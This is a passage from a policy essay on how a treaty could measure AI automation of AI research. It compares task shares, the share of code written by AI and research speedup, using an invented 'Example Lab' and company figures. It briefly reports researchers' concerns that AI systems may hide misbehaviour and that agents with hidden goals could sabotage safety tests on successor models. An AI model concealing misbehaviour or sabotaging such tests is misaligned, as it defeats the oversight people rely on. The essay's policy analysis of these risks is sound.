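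Engineers constantly try to make inference, which means running a finished model, cheaper. This work should count as AI research because it can let a lab run more research agents on the same chips. If engineers at the invented Example Lab halved the computing power each research agent needed, its 20,000 research-agent chips could run twice as many agents. The work arguably falls outside CSET's definition because it doesn't make the model more capable, and a company could fairly call it cost-cutting.

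### Product engineers at Example Lab

Product engineers build the apps, billing systems and interfaces through which a company sells its models. Most of this work has no effect on research. Coding tools are an exception, because the company's own researchers also use them.

Suppose Example Lab employs 500 product engineers in addition to its 1,000 research staff. The engineers' work adds 15 kinds of task, and AI does 6 of them. All of the company's figures are invented.

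| Scope | People | Kinds of task | Done by AI | Share done by AI | Research-agent chips per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 1,000 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 20 |
| Research and product engineering | 1,500 | 75 | 60 | 80% | 13.3 |

The research is the same in both rows. Example Lab would meet a threshold of 85% of tasks under the first definition but not the second, so a company near the threshold would have good reason to argue that its product engineers do AI R&D.

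In the last column, the number of chips per person falls by a third because the second row adds the product engineers but not the agents that help them. If those agents ran on another 10,000 chips, there would be 30,000 chips for 1,500 people, which is again 20 per person. For each activity, the treaty has to count or exclude the people, tasks and machines together. The simplest rule would exclude product engineering, except for work on tools that the research staff or research agents use.

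### An exemption for safety research

Many people who want to slow automated AI research want to exempt safety research. If a laboratory crossed a threshold, Fist and colleagues would encourage it to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work into safety research, defences for society and new applications. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly when AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. If safety research is already slower, it needs the extra AI labour more, so a limit that covered it might even do harm.

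Both kinds of research can use the same agents, chips and code. Fist and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Fist and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI is acquiring the judgement that AI research in general requires. A safety exemption would have covered the project, even though it was automated AI research by ordinary standards.

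The results can also serve both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, came partly out of safety research and then helped to make chatbots useful enough to sell. An exemption would therefore share the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, because an inspector could read every line of such a project's code and still not know which purpose it served.

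Pistillo and colleagues fear that AI agents with hidden goals could sabotage safety tests on their successors. An unlimited exemption would let a laboratory hand those tests entirely to AI and stay below the threshold.

A fixed allowance for safety research would be easier to police than an exemption. The treaty would count all research, but each laboratory could use a set amount of extra computing power for safety projects it had registered in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a state hold up to one tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals. If Example Lab's allowance were 2,000 chips, it could gain at most 2,000 chips by passing off other research as safety work. The draft treaty on superintelligence is much stricter, because the parties would assume that a developer that exceeded its limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, whatever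 the developer said about its purpose.

### Company, data centre or country

A company is the obvious unit to measure because it has a payroll, accounts and a codebase, but it can divide itself into smaller companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses this by counting a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its "affiliates". A developer counts as large if the group has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The House referred the bill to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

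Its definition of an affiliate shows that such a rule is easy to get wrong. The definition covers entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly, which the usual legal phrase "directly or indirectly" would have included. Any definition based on control also leaves out independent firms that cooperate by contract.

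The bill also applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a very large model themselves. A company could download an open model or buy access to a commercial one and run thousands of copies as research agents without being covered. Some of Example Lab's customers might use its models and chips for their own AI research without Example Lab knowing the purpose. It makes more sense to count this research as the customer's than as Example Lab's, since the customer sets the tasks and keeps the results. This rule would also stop a laboratory from avoiding reporting by renting all its agents from another company. The seller would have to report its largest buyers.

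Universities and open-source developers produce ideas that every company uses, but including all of them would mean inspecting thousands of small groups. Leaving them out is fairly safe if the treaty sets a minimum amount of computing power above which any organisation counts, including a university with an enormous cluster. The draft treaty's minimum for monitoring is very low, covering any linked set of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip.

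Drafters could also make the data centre the unit, since a rival can see it by satellite. This works better for training than for research, because a company's agents may run in several data centres that each serve other tenants too, and its researchers usually work somewhere else.

Measuring automation across a state's whole industry would remove any benefit from splitting companies, but the average could hide a fully automated laboratory. If a country has ten laboratories of equal size, and AI does half the research at nine of them and all of it at the tenth, the national figure is only 55%.

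The danger comes from whichever group is building the next model, and that group may include several firms. One might supply the model, another the chips and a third the training environments. A treaty could therefore treat organisations as a single unit if they share unreleased models, research code or unpublished results. The threshold would apply to each unit separately, and each government would be responsible for the units on its territory, as it already is for private chemical plants. The evidence of sharing would be in contracts and access logs, so a rival state could check it only with spies or inspectors inside the companies.

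## Measuring the share of research tasks done by AI

Once a treaty has fixed which research counts and whose it is, the most direct way to measure automation is to work out how much of that research AI does. Inspectors would list the tasks that make up AI R&D, rate how far AI does each one, give each task a weight and add up the results. The total is the task share:

task share = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

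Here *n* is the number of tasks, *a* is 1 if AI does the task and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1. The sum is easy to calculate, but two governments would get the same answer only if they agreed on the list of tasks, every *a* and every *w*.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. It is too coarse for measuring the share of AI research tasks done by AI. The entry closest to an AI researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. In June 2026, Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore proposed a list for AI research alone in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. They compiled over sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own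 brainstorming, in six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company.

The fourth category, "Run", shows how fine the list is. The work in it might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software, and end with a set of results. It has three parts:

1. Monitoring runs, which means watching training and testing while they are under way, catching faults and getting the run back on course.
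2. Operating the hardware, so that large clusters of chips stay healthy and busy and recover quickly from failures.
3. Keeping the finished models that users rely on stable and fast.

Each part then divides into individual tasks. A treaty that excluded product engineering would have to remove some tasks from the third part, since most of the work of keeping a chatbot online at busy hours doesn't contribute to research.

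Epoch AI's researchers gave every task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it.

| Rating | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with a lookup, an idea or the wording of a report |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and checks everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
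| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a training run goes wrong. An AI system that sends the engineer a chart of the fault would rate about 2. If the engineer tells it which saved copy of the model to go back to and it does the rest, that is a 3. If it finds the fault and restarts the run, and the engineer approves the repair, that is a 4. If it does all of this before the engineer hears about the fault, or without the engineer ever hearing about it, that is a 5.

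Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. They intended the list as a better signal for forecasters, who tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and did not propose it as a legal trigger.

### Which rating counts as "done by AI"

The formula requires a yes or no for each task, but the scale has six levels, so a treaty would have to specify the level at which a task counts as "done by AI". Anthropic's figures show how much the measured share depends on that choice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measurements to let outsiders follow the company's work, the first of which is the share of its AI R&D done by AI. The results for August use Epoch AI's scale. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to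 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's R&D work, and that the share at "collaborates" or higher is above 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work.

Anthropic's share for the same month was therefore 0%, 26% or more than 90%, depending on the cut-off. Drafters could avoid cut-offs by scoring each rating as a fraction of 5 and taking the average, which would put Anthropic between 59% and 65%. But that treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a rival state is unlikely to see them as equal.

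If a treaty counted every task rated 3 or higher, Anthropic would already be past almost any threshold, and the United States would be unlikely to sign. If it counted only tasks rated 5, the measure would stay at zero until very late, and a company could keep it there by having someone approve each result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a task can rate a 4 without any human understanding what the AI did, because the definition requires only supervision and approval.

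That leaves 4 as the sensible cut-off, but at least 64% of the work at Anthropic rated exactly 3, one step below. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is how closely a person directed the work, and reasonable people will judge that differently. If a more generous judge moved a quarter of the 3s up to 4, Anthropic's share would rise from 26% to about 42% without any change at the company.

The share is also rising quickly. It was below 1% in February 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), and reached about a quarter within six months. A treaty that relied on annual reports could miss most of such a rise, so the share needs to be measured frequently. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes similar figures, has named a level at which it would limit its own research.

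### Who gives the ratings

Anthropic built its own list of tasks, IT之家 reports. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and arranged them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

Anthropic therefore used its own AI to judge how much of the work its AI had done. The ratings may still be accurate, and no human team could read the records of 15,000 tasks every month, but a foreign government would have no reason to trust the ratings. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), outside verification would require a method that all companies share and a check of the judging model by a third party or another company's model. Under a treaty,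 the United States and China could each use its own model to rate the same records, and send human inspectors to examine the tasks on which the two ratings differed.

Both would need the records for that, and companies guard them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems and assesses their risks, has already closely examined evidence from the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a related subject, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, even for people who saw all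 of it.

A Chinese inspector would ask for the same documents on behalf of the kind of competitor Anthropic had in mind. If inspectors could share only their conclusions, each government would have to rely on them without seeing the evidence, even when deciding whether to carry out sabotage, which MAIM's supporters want the threshold to justify.

### How much each task weighs

At Example Lab, the invented company, AI does 54 of the 60 kinds of research task. Suppose that the other six took up 10% of staff time before automation, and that they decide how the company uses 80% of its experimental compute, the computing power it spends on experiments. Three reasonable sets of weights then give these results:

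| Weight of a task | What this assumes | Task share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 60 | Every entry on the list matters as much as every other | 90% |
| Staff time it took before automation | A task matters as much as the human labour it used to need | 90% |
| Experimental compute it controls | A task matters as much as the experiments it decides | 20% |

Equal weights are the easiest to apply but also the easiest to manipulate, because the share then depends on how finely someone divided the work. Splitting each of the six human tasks in two would lower Example Lab's share to 82% (54 of 66), and merging all six into one would raise it to 98% (54 of 55). Epoch AI's researchers split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and they made finer divisions where a task needs "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. That rule is good for seeing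 which work is left for humans, but it also adds tasks where AI is probably weakest, which would lower the share under equal weights.

Weighting tasks by time avoids this problem, because splitting a task in two doesn't change its total hours. In this example, time weights give the same 90% share as equal weights only because the six tasks out of 60 that AI doesn't do took a tenth of the time. If they had taken 40%, the share would be 60%. The hours must come from before automation. If Example Lab's 1,000 researchers now spend their whole day on those six tasks, using present hours would give the six tasks all the weight and make AI's share zero, even though AI does the other 54. But pre-automation hours become harder to establish every year, and a company founded in 2026 may never have worked without AI.

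Time is also a poor measure of a task's importance. A team might spend two weeks fixing the code for a large experiment that a senior researcher chose in an afternoon. Weighting by compute corrects for this if chips are the scarce resource and whoever directs them directs the research. If AI took over the six remaining tasks, the share would rise by 10 percentage points under the first two weightings and by 80 under the third. A government worried about the last steps to full automation would want a measure that rose sharply at that point.

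Weighting tasks by compute also has faults. Each experiment involves several tasks, including proposing it, writing the code and approving the budget. A treaty would have to assign the experiment's compute to one of these tasks by convention, much as START assigned warheads to bombers. A company could then leave that task to a person who accepted whatever the AI agents recommended. A single very large training run could also dominate a quarter's figure even if thousands of smaller decisions mattered more.

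METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a measure should still give some weight to how important each task is. The science-communication group Globaia summarises them as showing that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. Claude was already leading a quarter of the company's R&D work by then, but AI still couldn't make any major contribution entirely on its own in the parts of model training that matter most. AI probably takes over tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results first, and a plain count of tasks can't show whether it is taking over the harder ones too.

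Instead of using an average, drafters could set the threshold at the point where AI leads every task that must be automated before an intelligence explosion can begin, regardless of the other tasks. Epoch AI notes that an indicator built on its list would require knowing which tasks those are. They might include choosing research questions and designing experiments. This threshold would avoid the argument about weights, and it reflects how a few unautomated tasks can hold back a whole laboratory. But nobody has shown which tasks are necessary, and a company would know which few jobs to leave to people to stay below the threshold.

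### When the list goes out of date

Any list of research tasks describes how people did research at the time of writing. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless because having AI changes which work a company does.

Some tasks may disappear as AI takes over research. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises a piece of research. Human colleagues need such memos, but AI systems may have other ways of communicating with each other. If memo-writing stays on the list of tasks, the treaty has to specify whether a task that no one does counts as done by AI.

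New tasks also appear. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes staff turning to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing and monitoring the agents' output. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week. Hardly any of this work existed when the only AI tool researchers had was code completion, so a task list from that time would omit it.

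The last possibility, that AI systems reach the same end by a route that doesn't resemble human research, is harder to guard against. Epoch AI warns that a list based on human workflows would then "completely miss the action". Human researchers think hard about which experiment to run because their time and their chips are limited. A large fleet of agents might instead run thousands of small trials and keep whatever worked. An inspector with a list would find no AI carefully choosing experiments and mark that task as still human, or as not done at all, even though the laboratory was making rapid progress.

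A treaty could freeze its list of tasks or revise it, and the share done by AI can rise on a frozen list while falling on a revised one. Suppose a new model takes over three of the six tasks that humans still do at Example Lab, so that AI does 57 of the original 60. Meanwhile, five of the tasks that AI used to do become unnecessary, and ten new ones appear, mostly in supervising agents. AI does two of the new tasks. The share rises from 90% to 95% on the frozen list but falls to 83% on the revised list, where AI does 54 of 65 tasks. With a threshold of 92%, one government could correctly report from the frozen list that the laboratory had crossed it, while another correctly reported from the revised list that the laboratory was moving away from it.

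| | Frozen list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Figures from different years are comparable, and the parties know what they signed | It describes the research that the laboratory really does |
| Likely false alarm | AI does every listed task, but people do essential new ones | Drafters delete old human tasks that still matter |
| Likely missed crossing | An obsolete "human" task keeps the share below 100% | The company invents work for people to do |
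| Main source of dispute | Whether the list still means anything | Every revision |

Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer prices, because the goods that households buy keep changing. Many update the basket every year and price the old and new versions for the same month, so that they can join the two series. The parties to a treaty could do the same by rating every laboratory on both the old and new task lists at each changeover. They would still have to agree on the new list, and a government whose laboratory was close to the threshold would have a reason to stall. The treaty could borrow START's default for disputed missiles and use whichever list gave the higher share until the parties agreed. Example Lab's share is higher on the frozen list, at 95%, so its government would have good reason to settle.

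### The forecast of 99% by 2032

The best-known forecast of task automation is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa. The project, which took about 15 hours, simplified the earlier AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact timing.

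In the model, the fraction *f* of tasks that AI can do depends on "effective compute", *E*, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₅₀)^*v*

*E*₅₀ is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026, that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. He let 1/*v* range from 1.5 to 4.2, which means that going from 50% to 73% would take about 4 to 67 times as much effective compute.

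With a middle value of 2.85 for 1/*v*, going from 50% to 99% takes 99^2.85 (roughly 490,000) times as much effective compute. At the starting growth rate of thirteenfold a year (5 × 2.6), that increase takes about five years, or a little over six if the starting share is 25%. By this rough calculation, the share would reach 99% between early 2031 and spring 2032. Kwa's simulations also include slower growth in computing power, the rising difficulty of each further improvement, and the way automation itself speeds up research. The date is most sensitive to *v* and to how quickly research gets harder, and Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". He doubts the model can be tested on past data, because there was so little automation before 2025.

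Kwa matched the starting share of 25–50% to estimates that AI was making researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive, rather than deriving it from a list of tasks. He assumed that AI does its tasks so fast that only the human ones take time, so his percentage measures something different from Anthropic's. The share of work that Claude led was below 1% in February 2026, a month after Kwa's starting date, and reached 26% by August. With the same middle value and growth rate, Kwa's model would take about four years to go from 1% to 26%. The difference is probably partly because automation is moving faster than Kwa assumed and partly because a rating of 4 measures something other than his *f*, since one good model release can move many tasks from 3 to 4 at once.

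Others have repeated the forecast with fewer qualifications than Kwa gave it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as a model that one of its researchers published. By August, Fist and colleagues cited the original, unrevised figure as METR's own estimate that AI will automate over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. By then, another METR researcher had written in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January 2026 forecasts of AI's software engineering ability already felt "much too conservative" a month later. Her judgement covers only software engineering and gives no new date for 99% automation.

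For a treaty, the shape of the curve matters more than the date. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 although AI never does every task. None of those simulations would cross a threshold at 100% of tasks, so states would have to choose a number somewhat below that. A short list of tasks is too coarse to measure such a number. With 60 equally weighted tasks, the share jumps from 98.3% to 100% when AI takes over the last one, so no laboratory could be at 99%. Anthropic's 378 categories would allow steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, but two governments would then have 378 ratings to dispute.

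## Using the share of code written by AI

The share of code written by AI is an obvious candidate for a threshold. A computer can count lines of code, whereas two governments could dispute hundreds of task ratings one by one. The share is also the figure companies most often give the public as a sign of how far they have automated their own work.

### What the companies have reported

Programmers at a large company keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change with its date and author. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and merges it into the shared codebase once it passes review.

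Anthropic has given the most precise figures. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May, up from the "low single digits" before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Claude was writing over 90% of contributions to the codebase by September 2026, citing the amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

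Chan and colleagues cite an early 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that 50% of Google's new code was written by AI. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later gave a figure of 75% in a conference keynote. Bodkin and colleagues quote his description of that code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

OpenAI's 80% figure is the least certain. It comes from a talk by its president, Greg Brockman, at an investors' event on 30 April 2026, which The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reported as a statement about OpenAI's own code. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he is advising startup founders. He tells them that over December coding agents went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", and doesn't mention OpenAI's codebase in that passage. Earlier in April, he had used the same two numbers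 on a podcast for a different quantity, the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which presented the company's own measurements in September, gives no code share. The company explained that the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

All of these figures come from American companies. A treaty would need figures from Chinese developers as well, calculated in the same way.

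### Five ways to count the same month

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Production code is the code that a company's products and systems run on. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Both numbers appear in the same report, so headlines differed. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder published *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a widely shared post that claimed 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents".

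Anthropic considers the production figure conservative. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's code, and some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude were generated by ordinary software rather than written by hand. A more serious problem for a treaty about research is that researchers write a great deal of experimental code that never reaches production, so the figure leaves out much of the code closest to research.

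The choice of definition can also change the date of a crossing by months. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. A rival that relied on his statement would have concluded that Anthropic crossed 90% that year, but the production figure for May 2026 was still only "more than 80%".

Companies can also count different units. The first coding assistants offered to finish the line a programmer was typing, and a company could count the suggestions that programmers accepted. Agents write whole files by themselves. If a company counts every change in which AI played some part, one accepted suggestion counts as much as a thousand lines from an agent. The Next Web points out that Brockman's 80% could refer either to lines of code or to changes in which AI played some part. Amplifying's *State of the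 Coding Agent Market* (2026), which counts the public output of coding agents, has a similar difficulty because it measures OpenAI's agent in pull requests and another company's in snapshots saved after every prompt.

Suppose Example Lab merges a million lines of code in a month, in 10,000 separate changes. AI wrote 900,000 of the lines, and ordinary software generated 60,000 of the remaining 100,000. The staff and their agents also produced four million lines of scripts and experimental code that they never merged. AI wrote 3,960,000 of those lines.

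| What the company counts | AI's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 900,000 of 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Merged lines, leaving out those from ordinary software | 900,000 of 940,000 | 96% |
| All lines, merged or not | 4,860,000 of 5,000,000 | 97% |
| Merged changes in which AI wrote every line | 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| Merged changes in which AI wrote any line | 9,900 of 10,000 | 99% |

Example Lab would exceed a 95% threshold on three of these counts and fall below it on the other two. Drafters could solve this problem by agreeing on a counting rule, as they did for bombers. Counting merged lines, excluding those from ordinary software, would be a reasonable choice if the treaty also required laboratories to merge or archive their experimental code.

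### More code from the same engineers

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, 金融界 cites a figure from the amended filing that is more than 45 times the 2024 level. The third-quarter figure appears to be an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a great deal, so the two figures may not be comparable.

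Neither multiple measures productivity. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. In its August 2026 risk report, the company estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

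More lines can mean worse code. A programmer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the program. Another who copies the same 50 lines into ten files has added 500 lines and made the program harder to maintain. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. A company with a target to meet could easily produce more code than it needed, although Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

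Some of the extra code is useful but has little to do with research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If a treaty excluded product engineering, whoever counted the code would have to find fixes like these and leave them out.

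The amount of code not attributed to AI can grow even when AI's share is high, because the total has grown so much. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and the company attributes 80% of it to Claude, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output. With the later figures of 45 times and 90%, the remainder is about 4.5 times the 2024 output. Few engineers can type that much more than before, so much of the remainder is probably code generated by ordinary software or by AI that the company failed to attribute.

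### Writing the code and choosing the research

The share of code written by AI can't rise above 100%, and in January 2026 some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said they had already reached that point (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). But a month later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading less than 1% of the company's R&D work.

An engineer can write no code and still make the important decisions about it. Brockman described an OpenAI engineer who had prepared a design document for a complicated optimisation that his team planned to spend a week on. He gave the document to a model before going to bed. Overnight, the model wrote the code, found that it was slow, measured where the time was going and improved it. AI wrote all the code, but the engineer had chosen the problem and designed the solution.

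AI would write 100% of the code both in a laboratory full of such engineers and in one with no staff. Current companies are much closer to the first case. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its researchers' coding agents wrote between January and August 2026. Anthropic finds that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

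Anthropic nevertheless thinks the automation of routine work matters a great deal. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at that work. This is a fair reason to worry about automation even before AI can choose research questions well, but a weaker reason to count code, because a company can write ten times as much code without running any more experiments.

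The compiler, an older kind of automation, shows the same problem. Compilers translate the code people write into instructions a chip can run. They have produced nearly all machine code for decades, so by that measure programming was almost fully automated long before language models existed. Programmers had moved to more abstract languages, which, as Chan and colleagues note, let them write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. A researcher who describes an experiment in English and lets an agent write the Python has made a similar move. The comparison isn't exact, since a compiler follows fixed rules and an agent makes many choices of its own, but the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how many of those choices matter. It is not among the fourteen metrics Chan and colleagues propose for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects.

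### An early warning

The measure has practical advantages. A company can calculate it automatically every day at almost no cost. Version control keeps the old code, so inspectors could apply a new counting rule to earlier years wherever the record shows which code came from AI. That would be much harder with task ratings, which depend on how people worked at the time. Companies already publish the figure, and Anthropic has included it in a filing with the US securities regulator, where a false statement can have legal consequences.

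The code share also rose early. Anthropic's went from almost nothing to more than 80% in about fifteen months, and much of that rise probably came before Claude led any noticeable part of the company's research. If states had agreed in 2024 to begin talks when any laboratory reached 50%, the talks would probably have started before the share of research led by AI began to rise steeply. That opportunity has passed for the leading American companies, but the measure could still give warning about a laboratory further behind.

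A rival could follow part of the trend without anyone's permission, though the codebases that matter most to a treaty are private. Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Bodkin and colleagues looked at public projects from AI developers and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the middle of the year. They call this a minimum, because an agent on a programmer's own computer may leave no trace.

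### What a rival could infer from 90%

AI writes 90% of the code merged at Example Lab, which is close to the share Anthropic reported for September 2026. From this figure, a rival government could reasonably conclude that the laboratory has capable coding agents and that its engineers rely on them. It would learn very little about whether the research still depends on the 1,000 staff.

Suppose the rival had put the chance that Example Lab was fully automated at 5% before it saw the figure. A fully automated laboratory would almost certainly have a code share of at least 90%. But if 95% of leading laboratories that still depend on their staff would also have one, the rival's estimate should rise only to 5.2%:

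0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.052

A share this high would have been extraordinary in early 2025. If only 5% of laboratories that depended on their staff had reached it, that share would have raised the estimate to about 51%.

The rival could learn more from a low share. If it trusted a count showing that AI had written only 20% of Example Lab's code, it could be nearly certain that the lab had not fully automated its research. A treaty could therefore exempt laboratories with a low share from closer inspection, though few leading laboratories would still qualify.

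At 90%, the rival would learn more from the lines that AI didn't write. Of those 100,000 lines, 60,000 came from ordinary software and 40,000 from people. If the 40,000 include the short files that specify which experiments to run, the staff are still directing at least some of the research. If the 40,000 are only minor corrections, the staff may be directing the research through instructions to their agents, or not at all.

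## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

A rival government has little reason to care who types the code at Example Lab. It fears that the lab's models will improve too fast for anyone to respond, so it would most like to know their pace of improvement. Research speedup compares two paces for the same organisation:

research speedup = pace of AI progress with AI help ÷ pace of AI progress without it

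A lab with a speedup of 2 makes as much progress in one year as it would in two without AI. Speedup tracks the danger more closely than the share of tasks or code that AI handles, because it rises only when automation makes the models improve faster. It also isn't capped at 100%, as those shares are. But calculating it requires knowing the lab's pace both with and without AI, and labs can now observe only their pace with AI.

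### The human-only baseline

The human-only baseline is the pace of research without AI help. A few years ago, any lab could measure it from its own results, since AI contributed almost nothing to the research. Now every leading lab uses AI throughout its work, and there is no similar lab without AI to compare it to. Researchers have to estimate the baseline, either from the lab's pace before AI helped much or by working out how fast the same lab would progress today with its AI switched off.

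The two estimates can differ a great deal, because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose Example Lab's models improved by 10 points a year on some test before it had research agents, and still do, but its staff would manage only 5 points a year today without AI. The lab's speedup is 1 compared with its own past, and 2 compared with what its staff would manage today without AI.

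Something like this may already be happening. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic described internal use of AI as a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress, but did not yet see clear signs of a dramatic acceleration beyond that rate.

A historical baseline also attributes to AI the effects of anything else that has changed, such as a larger staff or more chips. But it has a great advantage for a treaty, because two governments could calculate it from the same records, whereas no records exist of a 2026 laboratory working without AI.

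### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold of this kind for automated AI R&D. The version that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to reach it. The first is for AI to be able to replace the company's whole research staff. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has sustained without them, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

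Since the lab has to double both baselines, the higher one determines the rate it must reach. In the example above, Example Lab would have to reach 20 points a year, even though AI already doubles what its staff could do alone.

The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Within weeks, outside readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, even though the sentence was short and only one company had to agree on it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress.

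The current text explains the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. So AI would have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress, the part it affects, to double the overall rate.

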